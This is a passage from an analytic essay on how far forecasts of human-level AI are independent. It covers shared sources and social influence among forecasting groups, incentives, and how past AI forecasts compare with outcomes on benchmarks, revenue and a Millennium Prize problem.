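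The usual example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes because they understand the mistake. Suppose people predict on average that 75% will say yes, and only 65% do. The method then chooses "no", the correct answer, because more people gave it than predicted. In tests that included general knowledge, medical diagnoses and auction prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority votes, according to MIT News.

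For AI forecasts, organisers would need to ask the same people for their own forecasts and for their predictions of what others will forecast. The 2022 tournament collected both, but LEAP's question about "rapid" progress collected only predictions about the panel. ESPAI asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical researcher, which is too vague for this purpose.

The harder requirement is that somebody in the crowd has specialised information. Seung told PsyPost that the method makes no assumption about who has it, only that it exists. Somebody knows the capital of Pennsylvania, but perhaps nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and the method would still produce an answer. Suppose 30% of a panel expects AGI before 2040. They know they are a minority and predict that 25% of the panel will agree with them, while everyone else predicts 10%. The average prediction is 14.5%,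 so "before 2040" is surprisingly popular and wins. That would be a good result if the minority worked at AI companies and had seen unreleased systems. But a minority that had talked itself into an unusual opinion, and knew the opinion was unusual, could produce the same numbers. The method is therefore better suited to questions about the next year or two, on which some panelists probably have knowledge that others lack.

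### When everyone agrees too well

Beyond a certain point, more agreement can be a reason for less confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through the example of a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. But one line-up in a hundred is badly run, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and then 90% of witnesses pick him whether he is guilty or not.

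If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, three witnesses who all choose the suspect raise it to about 94%, but ten who all choose him raise it to only about 59%. In a fair line-up, ten witnesses are very unlikely to all choose the suspect even if he is guilty, because each has nearly an even chance of missing him. In a biased line-up, all ten choose him about a third of the time. Unanimity among ten witnesses therefore suggests that the line-up was biased, in which case their choices are almost no evidence of the suspect's guilt. Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, the high court, freed a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

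The same reasoning applies to dates if forecasts are closer together than the forecasters' usual accuracy would lead us to expect. Individual answers to ESPAI are far too scattered to raise this concern, but small sets of estimates deserve more suspicion. The AI Futures team's dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher all fell within about a year and a half of one another, although the team used METR's estimate of the acceleration in AI progress, which was very rough. Methods with separate and equally rough inputs would probably have given more scattered dates. The most likely explanation is innocent, that the methods share authors and data, but it still means they should count as fewer independent estimates than the number of methods.

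## What sources and pressures do the forecasters share?

The groups that forecast human-level AI read one another's work, rely on many of the same measurements and sometimes share members. Several of these links are publicly documented, and they show that the forecasts are not independent. It is harder to establish how much a link changed anyone's forecast date, or whether the change made the forecast less accurate.

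### Forecasters who read one another

Metaculus users could see survey results before they made their first forecasts of general AI. The early text of the weakly general AI question, which Our World in Data preserves, begins with two expert surveys. In one, half the researchers gave HLMI at least even odds by 2040. In the other, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 2040 to well past 2100. The early Metaculus forecasts, from only about 20 people, had a median of 2050, which they might have reached without the surveys. But anyone who anchored on the surveys' 2040 was using a date for a much harder target than the question's four tests.

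More recently, a small team's forecast has reached Metaculus users. After the AI Futures Project published its new dates on 10 November 2026, the post appeared among the top "key factors" on the Metaculus page for general AI, as did the statement "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself". Some users had therefore read the post and thought it relevant, though the page doesn't show how many changed their forecasts because of it.

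Some people also belong to more than one group. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and published the 80,000 Hours review of expert forecasts. He joined the LEAP panel in August. Sarma and colleagues then cited his review as evidence that prediction markets had moved earlier. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on general AI, also co-wrote a model at Epoch AI that forecasts AI from computing power. Sarma and colleagues discuss forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo in their review and thank them for feedback on it.

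This overlap is acceptable in a small field, and a forecaster can belong to several groups without conforming to them. Todd, for example, expected AI to complete six-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, while most LEAP forecasters expected three-hour ones. One panelist among hundreds can also hardly move a median. The overlap matters more to people who read reviews of the forecasts. Someone who sees the Metaculus date move earlier, then reads about it in Todd's review and the RAND review, has learned of the same change three times.

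One forecaster has said how colleagues affected his numbers. In August 2026 Eli Lifland and colleagues estimated from surveys of Anthropic's staff that the gain in coding speed from AI was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo, one of the three authors, used five months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose impression was that the gain was growing more slowly. With 3.5 months, the team's simple formula would have put the Automated Coder in November 2027 rather than May 2028, so deference may have added up to six months. Deferring was sensible if his colleagues knew something he didn't, but anyone who counts Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt as three separate forecasters is counting part of the last two opinions twice.

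### The same measurements and the same news

Forecasters who never see one another's forecasts may still start from the same data. Cotra's 2020 model, often called "biological anchors", relied on the growth of computing power. Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by modelling how AI would speed up AI research, and the AI Futures Project drew on a simple model of his. According to Sarma and colleagues, putting newer data into these older models gives central estimates of around 2030 rather than 2040. The shift is a reasonable response to the data, but it doesn't independently confirm the revisions of other forecasters who followed the same trends.

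Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. An error in projecting this growth would affect everyone who relied on it, even people who disagreed about much else. Suppose one modeller thinks human-level AI needs 1,000 times today's computing power and another thinks it needs a million times. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones:

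years to wait = log(increase needed) ÷ log(growth per year)

| Growth in computing power | Wait if AI needs 1,000 times more | Wait if AI needs 1,000,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 years | 15.1 years |

If both modellers expect fivefold growth and it slows to 2.5-fold, both forecasts will be too early, and a reader could not have detected the error by comparing their dates.

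METR's measurements have become another common starting point. The AI Futures Project relied on them for both its original model and its November revision. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists for an AGI date in the same wave of questions as a forecast of METR's time horizons, so the panelists all encountered the measure. Using it is sensible, since few other organisations measure how long a task AI can complete, and forecasters who use it can still disagree about how fast the trend will continue. Sarma and colleagues report that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that rate continued, AI could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s, but if a recent acceleration persisted, it could do so by late 2026 or early 2027. However, forecasters who all rely on METR's measurements can't use one another's forecasts to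 detect a flaw in its tasks.

News can change the forecasts even of people who use no forecasting model. The AI researchers and Metaculus users both moved their dates much closer shortly after ChatGPT's release. In 2026 the news was about mathematics. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

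The mathematical results are real, and forecasters have good reason to consider them. But a forecaster who moves the date for human-level AI earlier because of a proof is assuming that whatever worked in mathematics will also work elsewhere. Mathematics suits AI training unusually well because a computer can check a proof. If the same methods don't work for running a laboratory or a company, everyone who made that assumption will have predicted too early a date, no matter how many forecasters agreed.

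### Two groups that changed direction together

In 2025, Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project both moved their forecasts later, and in 2026 both moved them earlier. This could mean that one group followed the other, which the order of events partly tests.

Between June and October 2026 at the latest, the Metaculus date for general AI moved 27 months earlier, from February 2033 to November 2030. It moved another seven months, to April 2030, after the AI Futures Project's November post. Copying that post can therefore explain at most seven of the 34 months. The team had also published an update in August, but it changed the team's own dates only slightly.

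It is harder to tell which of the 2025 revisions came first. The Metaculus forecast had moved more than three years later by mid-October, and according to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later partly because it corrected an omission in its own model. Metaculus users who had never relied on that model had no reason to react to the correction, so the two groups may have moved their forecasts later for partly different reasons.

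Even knowing exactly when forecasters changed their dates wouldn't tell us why. Suppose METR reports that AI progress is accelerating. Vera studies the report and moves her date for human-level AI three years earlier, and a week later Tom does the same. He may have copied Vera or taken a week to read the report himself, and the published dates would be the same either way.

A shared mistake is better evidence of copying. If Vera misreads a speedup of 1.7 as 2.7 and Tom's explanation also contains 2.7, he almost certainly got it from her. A bare date seldom contains such a mistake, but written work does. For example, Sarma and colleagues mix up two surveys' definitions of HLMI, so a future article with the same mix-up will probably have taken it from their review. However, large language models drafted most of that review, and another writer who used the same models might get the same mistake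 from them without having seen the review.

### What happens when people see one another's estimates

Researchers have used questions with known answers to test how people's estimates are affected by seeing other people's. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of 12. The students answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers. For another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two they saw everybody's answers.

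When students could see others' estimates, the spread of their answers narrowed sharply, and the true answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The students grew more confident, although their combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

An invented example shows how all this can happen at once. Three forecasters give dates for human-level AI, which will in fact arrive in 2040. They then see one another's dates and revise:

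| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 2038, 2048, 2058 | 2045, 2048, 2051 |
| Average | 2048 | 2048 |
| Squared error of the average | 64 | 64 |
| Spread (average squared distance from the average) | 67 | 6 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 131 | 70 |

The last three rows always obey the same equation:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the average + spread

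If the spread shrinks after forecasters see one another's answers, and the average stays the same, their individual forecasts must on the whole have become more accurate. But a government that consults all three has lost information, because the first range included 2040 and the second doesn't.

Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's estimate. He describes a larger experiment, which he and his colleagues first published in 2017, in which 1,360 people recruited online estimated such things as the calories in a meal or the sweets in a jar. Everyone gave an estimate and revised it twice. The control groups revised alone, while the other participants were in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In 13 "decentralised" networks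 everyone had the same number of connections, and in 13 "centralised" ones a single person had far more than the others.

In the decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. But the average individual's error fell by 23%, the group median's error by 12% and the group mean's error by 10%.

Becker found that people with larger errors revised their answers more, which gave the better guessers more influence and so improved the mean. Averaging with one's neighbours doesn't by itself make a group more accurate. Say a jar holds 100 sweets, and one person guesses 100 and another 200. If each moves halfway towards the other, both end at 150, where the mean already was. If the first moves only a quarter of the way and the second three-quarters, both end at 125. In the centralised networks, by contrast, the group improved if the central person's estimate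 lay in the direction of the truth and got worse if it didn't.

Later work makes the two experiments' disagreement look less stark. A mathematical model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) implies that a group's starting accuracy and diversity determine whether influence helps. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralised influence tended to help when a few people had made enormous overestimates. Those overestimates pull a simple average far too high, but a person placed at the centre by chance is unlikely to have made one. When the first estimates were spread more evenly, decentralised influence did better.

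Some forecasts of human-level AI are extreme, including those of the researchers who answered "never". But survey organisers and Metaculus already combine forecasts in ways that limit the effect of a few extreme dates, so a central figure has less error to correct. Centralisation is still a danger. Metaculus users all see the same community prediction, which is a decentralised arrangement if they respond to it similarly. But when most of them also read METR and the AI Futures Project, those two small teams are near the centre of the network, and the group's accuracy depends heavily on theirs.

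Becker's more hopeful result also requires that better-informed people revise their estimates less than others do. That is plausible when people are guessing the number of sweets in a jar. With human-level AI, nobody knows whether the stubborn forecasters are the well-informed ones, and a forecaster can be stubborn because she has staked her reputation on a date. Influence may also be weaker outside the laboratory. The students in Zurich had no prior commitment to a number of murders, whereas participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament argued about AI for four months and hardly changed their forecasts. The people most open to influence are probably those who start without a view of their own, and a public site attracts many of them.

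### Who becomes a forecaster, and who gains from an early date

Self-selection can affect panels and Metaculus as well as surveys, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to take part. Many of them also belong to the same social circles, as shown by participants' ties to the effective altruism movement in the 2022 tournament and on LEAP.

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Yet in the same review they rate the general shift to earlier dates as a highly robust signal, on a scale meant to reflect independence as well as consistency. These judgements are hard to reconcile, and the warning seems better founded. However, LEAP's overall forecasts hardly changed when the organisers gave less weight to panelists with effective altruism ties. Either effective altruism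 has no distinctive effect on these forecasts, or its views have already spread to the other people who agree to join such a panel.

Financial incentives could also favour early dates, because an AI company that expects human-level AI soon can more easily attract investors and staff. The largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and some observers treat this investment as a forecast in itself. Sarma and colleagues object that the companies spending the most often make the boldest predictions, so the spending and the predictions don't confirm each other. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it isn't convinced that human-level AI is near.

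Incentives can affect forecasters' data as well as their opinions. Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from people who work at AI companies, and even their honest impressions may be unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then. Still, the AI Futures Project uses Anthropic staff's own estimates, and other forecasters use its results, so any exaggeration by the staff could affect all of these forecasts. Kokotajlo replies that a steady exaggeration would not create a rising trend. That argument supports his estimate of the doubling time, but not his starting level, which he set at half of what the staff reported.

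Some incentives favour later dates. Superforecasters have a professional interest in AI not replacing them soon. When the Forecasting Research Institute published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the best answer was superforecasters and AI together. If this interest affects superforecasters' dates for AGI, it doesn't show in LEAP, where they gave a slightly earlier date than the experts.

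A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, which complicates the idea of independence. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and the industry planned around his prediction because no company wanted to fall behind it. He called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If AI companies build data centres because forecasters expect human-level AI by 2030, the forecasters may be right partly because the companies acted on their forecasts. Their agreement would then influence when human-level AI arrives, as well as being evidence about the date.

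### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Many people suspect that forecasters choose dates that would let them see human-level AI, or be saved by it, before they die. This is sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law. If it were true, forecasters could share this bias without having read anything in common.

Most forecasters are young enough to expect several more decades of life, so a date within a forecaster's lifetime is weak evidence that she tied her prediction to her lifespan. Anyone under 50 who honestly believes that AI is 25 years away will give such a date. A better test is to compare forecasters of different ages. If they tend to predict AI just before their own deaths, a 60-year-old who expects to live another 20 years should predict it much sooner than a 30-year-old who expects another 50. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 AI predictions and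 did not find it. Many people put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, but that habit would lead forecasters of both ages to give the same date.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is further evidence against the idea that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Among respondents who named a year by which they gave even odds, the median was 20 years away for high-level machine intelligence and 70 years away for full automation of labour. Few working researchers can expect to live another 70 years. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the hope should have been equally strong in both groups. If it had much effect on the answers, both medians should have fallen within a lifetime. It may still affect some individuals, particularly those who hope that AI will cure ageing, but it can't explain much of the agreement between groups.

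### How to tell shared evidence from shared bias

Organisers could test whether discussion produces agreement by collecting sealed forecasts before anyone discusses the question. Forecasters would then see each other's forecasts and revise their own. As in the Zurich experiment, a control group would revise without seeing the other forecasts, since people also change their minds when they think again. The discussion produced the agreement if the sealed dates were scattered and the revised ones weren't. If the sealed dates already agreed, the discussion can't have caused it, but earlier reading might have. Sealing therefore works best on questions for which nobody has published a forecast.

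*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) presents a way to identify the people who change their estimates least after seeing others'. An organiser could apply it to the forecasters' revisions and compare those people's dates with everyone else's. A large difference would suggest that influence had moved the group, but without known outcomes the organiser couldn't tell whose dates were right.

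Randomly varying what forecasters see would separate copying from common evidence more directly. LEAP already gives panelists background information, so it could divide them into four groups:

| | Sees METR's latest measurements | Doesn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Metaculus date | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Doesn't see the Metaculus date | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If group 2 moved towards the Metaculus date, its members were deferring to other forecasters, since they had seen no new evidence about AI. If group 3 moved as far as group 1, the measurements were enough to explain the change. The experiment would not require misleading anyone, but many panelists would already know both figures, which would make the effects look smaller than they are.

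The test is affordable only if the organisers ask each person twice. Suppose 400 panelists take part, 100 in each group, and individual dates typically differ from the average by 20 years. The difference between two groups' averages would then have a standard error of about 2.8 years:

20 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 2.8

Only a shift of five or six years would be distinguishable from chance. If the organisers instead measured how far each panelist moved from an earlier forecast, and these movements typically varied by five years, the standard error would be 0.7 years and a shift of a year and a half would be detectable.

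An easier test would use the written reasons that LEAP already collects, since Murphy and colleagues wanted to learn why panelists hold their beliefs. A researcher could mark every explanation that relies on METR, set those forecasts aside and see whether the median changes. If the remaining panelists gave a similar date for unrelated reasons, the date would not depend on METR. But people don't always know or admit where their numbers came from. Kokotajlo said he had deferred to colleagues, but another forecaster might accept the Metaculus date because it seems reasonable, then write an explanation based on computing power.

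Forecasters with different training could expose assumptions that nobody in the field thinks to mention. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. Ideally, these forecasters would see the measurements but not the existing forecasts, because otherwise they might just adjust the dates they were shown. If historians who had never seen a forecast also arrived at the early 2030s from the data, the date would be unlikely to come from a habit peculiar to AI forecasters. If they said 2070, they might have missed something technical, or they might know how often a promising technology takes decades longer than its inventors expect. Their written reasons would help show which explanation was right.

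## Have the forecasters been wrong in the same direction?

Since 2021, AI has usually done better on tests of its abilities than researchers, superforecasters and standing panels expected, sometimes by a wide margin. But people who predicted that AI would replace workers, or match humans by a particular year, have more often been too early. Both findings come from comparing forecasts with outcomes, which tests for shared bias more directly than studying the forecasts alone.

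### What a shared error looks like

When forecasters' errors are independent, some forecasts should fall above the outcome and some below it. Suppose eight groups independently predict next year's best score on a test, and each is equally likely to guess too high or too low. The chance that all eight guess too low is 1 in 256. That result would be unsurprising if the groups shared a bias that lowered all their forecasts.

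A shared miss can also be bad luck. Everyone who gives a die a 17% chance of landing on six will look too pessimistic if it does, even though nobody made a mistake. Bias shows up only over several questions, when outcomes keep falling on the same side of the medians or events that forecasters thought unlikely keep happening. The outcomes also need separate causes, because eight questions about the same roll could produce eight misses but no more evidence than one.

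Revisions provide a partial test of bias before anyone knows the outcome. An unbiased forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because a forecaster who expects next year's news to move her date earlier should move it now. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, and in 2023 ESPAI's respondents moved their dates earlier again for two-thirds of the repeated tasks. This suggests the older forecasts put the milestones too late. Metaculus users show no such pattern, since in 2025 they moved their date for general AI later and in 2026 they moved it earlier.

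### A mathematical problem expected in 2054

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. AI solved one 21 months later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by an unreleased model, along with a version that a computer can check. The proof settles a question that had been open for about 90 years by showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time even when the flow starts out smooth.

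Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as "not without controversy". Two mathematicians had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and one of them asked whether OpenAI had trained its system on their drafts. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data had helped improve its models. The dispute affects who deserves credit, but it hardly affects the assessment of the forecast, which was about 28 years too late either way.

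OpenAI's staff were surprised too. The company had set the model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." LEAP's experts had been less pessimistic than the surveyed researchers. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. A success in 2026 is compatible with that forecast, though few panelists can have thought it likely. Todd, who is on the panel, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

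Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen, so this miss alone proves little. But LEAP's panelists also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel predicted less. Todd did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd blames part of his error on how he read the scores. While a benchmark is still hard, equal steps in ability tend to multiply the score instead of adding to it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. Someone who sees it gain two points in the first six months, and expects the same gain every six months, will predict 10% after two years, when the score will be 32%. Forecasters who make this mistake will all predict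 too low a score, even if they work independently.

Todd's forecasts also tended to fall between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and AI progress continued on the faster trend. Hedging this way was reasonable in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, but other forecasters who did the same would also have been too low.

### Scores on other tests

The 2022 persuasion tournament is better evidence than any single surprise, because its organisers wrote the questions in advance and later scored all 38 that had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

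| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. They made the opposite mistake about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So the participants did not underestimate technology in general, and whatever made their AI forecasts too low must have been more specific to AI.

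The tournament also shows the limits of averaging. Across all the resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. We would expect this if combining the forecasts removed individual errors and left a shared one. However, many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which also made the rule hard to beat.

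Forecasters underestimated AI in contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that true performance fell in "the far right tail" of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. They say that superforecasters missed by the widest margins and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also reports underestimation, but says that the experts did worse than the forecasters.

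Metaculus did better in Steinhardt's contests, where its crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Its record elsewhere is mixed. In Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), users forecast when AI would reach that score on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. Their median was July 2026, and they gave a 25% chance of it happening by June 2025, but AI reached it in December 2024. Only four people had forecast, so this is weak evidence about the site. On weakly general AI, which drew many more forecasters, the 2023 median of January 2026 was too early.

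ESPAI's respondents have given dates that were too late for other tasks besides the mathematical problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the 2022 round, held a few months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, as another case of researchers underestimating what AI could do. Some of the later forecasts have not come due. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave several tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing site and fine-tuning a language model. AI agents now complete software tasks long enough that those dates are more likely to prove too late than too early.

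LEAP's more recent forecasts show that AI progress can quickly catch up with a panel's forecasts, even when the panelists have seen the latest results. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that AI could complete software tasks of up to 1.5 hours with 80% success, and asked what the figure would be at the end of 2026. The median answers were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd's higher forecast of about six hours still looked on track in October.

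LEAP's panel also appears to have underestimated how much work AI would assist with. Todd reports that most panelists expected 4% by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. But the organisers had told the panel that the starting level was 2%, which later data revised to 4.1%. The panel therefore expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised data, the share grew by only about 40%. In that case, the panelists overestimated the growth, and their forecast was too low because the organisers gave all of them the same low starting figure.

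### A group that was mostly right

Underestimating AI is not universal among forecasters. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Most respondents were fairly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

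| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a score of 1 matches the human baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
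| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Mostly independent errors would produce this kind of scatter, though the forecasts still lean slightly low.

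OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, while the survey was open, which caused the jumps in the second column. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement was lower than what o3 had already scored by the end of 2024. The near-perfect 40% is therefore largely due to those who answered later. Before the announcement, the respondents were also too pessimistic, despite being among the people most inclined to expect rapid progress.

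### Predictions that came too early

The longest record of error about AI is in the other direction. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders, both made predictions that were decades too early. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Two years later Minsky predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

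Armstrong and Sotala found in their 2012 study that forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Every such forecast whose date has passed was too early. They also found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and that failed predictions looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University challenged the ESPAI results by citing 2012 research in which experts had been no more accurate than the public.

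Some shorter-range predictions by well-known people in AI have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five such predictions by September 2026, one as a success and four as failures. The success was a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Among the failures, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's methods, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

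Whether Hinton was wrong depends on how we read his prediction. The ledger's measure is jobs, and the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton's sentence was about whether machines or radiologists would do the work better, and a machine can beat radiologists at reading scans without replacing them. Many early predictions go wrong because the forecaster assumes that a new ability will quickly change who does the job.

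Todd is less critical of company leaders. He thinks they were the main group that was too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, but only slightly. Someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they raised to 75% in July. But revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

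The team's scenario was therefore too fast on most measures, but its later model was too slow. After the scenario, the team had moved its dates later in response to real evidence of slower progress. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speedup, to which the model had given less than a 4% chance. This put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Because the team overcorrected, its errors went in both directions, and shifting its forecasts by a fixed number of years would not improve them.

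### How many surprises were there?

The list of underestimates is long, but many of the entries may record the same event. Suppose one forecaster held the superforecasters' four probabilities from the 2022 tournament. If the four results had nothing to do with one another, the chance she gave to all of them together was:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

This is about 1 in 32,000, which would mean that she understood the subject very badly. But if faster progress in language models was the single cause of all four results, the chance she gave to all of them happening could be as high as 2.3% (about 1 in 43), the probability of the least likely one. A sensible forecaster will sometimes be surprised by an event that unlikely.

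The truth lies somewhere between. Epoch AI notes that scores on its survey's benchmarks rise and fall together across models, perhaps because they measure one underlying ability. Mathematics also appears again and again in the record, in MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Navier–Stokes proof. Revenue is a more separate test, because customers have to find a model useful enough to pay for it. Forecasters underestimated that too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. (Todd's own median of $225 billion, for a broader group of companies, may turn out too high.)

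The timing of a review can also make unbiased forecasters look biased. Suppose forecasters in 2024 expect AI to reach six milestones in 2028, and it reaches three in 2026 and the other three in 2030. Their errors balance, but a reviewer in late 2026 will find three milestones reached two years early and none reached late. Several forecasts in Todd's review were for the end of 2026, so at the time of the review AI could already have beaten them but could not yet have fallen short.

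Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so only predictions for years now past can have been proved wrong, and all of those were too early. A 1980 prediction of 2080 may turn out to be far too late, but nobody can show this yet. The failures that Armstrong and Sotala catalogued therefore prove that many predictions were too early, but not that the average prediction was.

Reviewers also choose which forecasts to check. AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", and loud predictions tend to be bold, so its list was likely to include many whose dates were too early. Todd scored mainly forecasts that he and LEAP's panelists had made about benchmarks and revenue, and found the opposite. Neither misreports the outcomes. The persuasion tournament and the survey of 421 people deserve more weight because their organisers fixed the questions beforehand. Their results support the view that forecasters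 have underestimated AI's performance on tests, but by less than the Millennium problem alone would suggest.

### From test scores to human-level AI

A forecaster who is wrong about tests need not be wrong about human-level AI by a similar amount. The wait for human-level AI has at least two parts:

total wait = time until AI masters the tests + time from there to human-level AI

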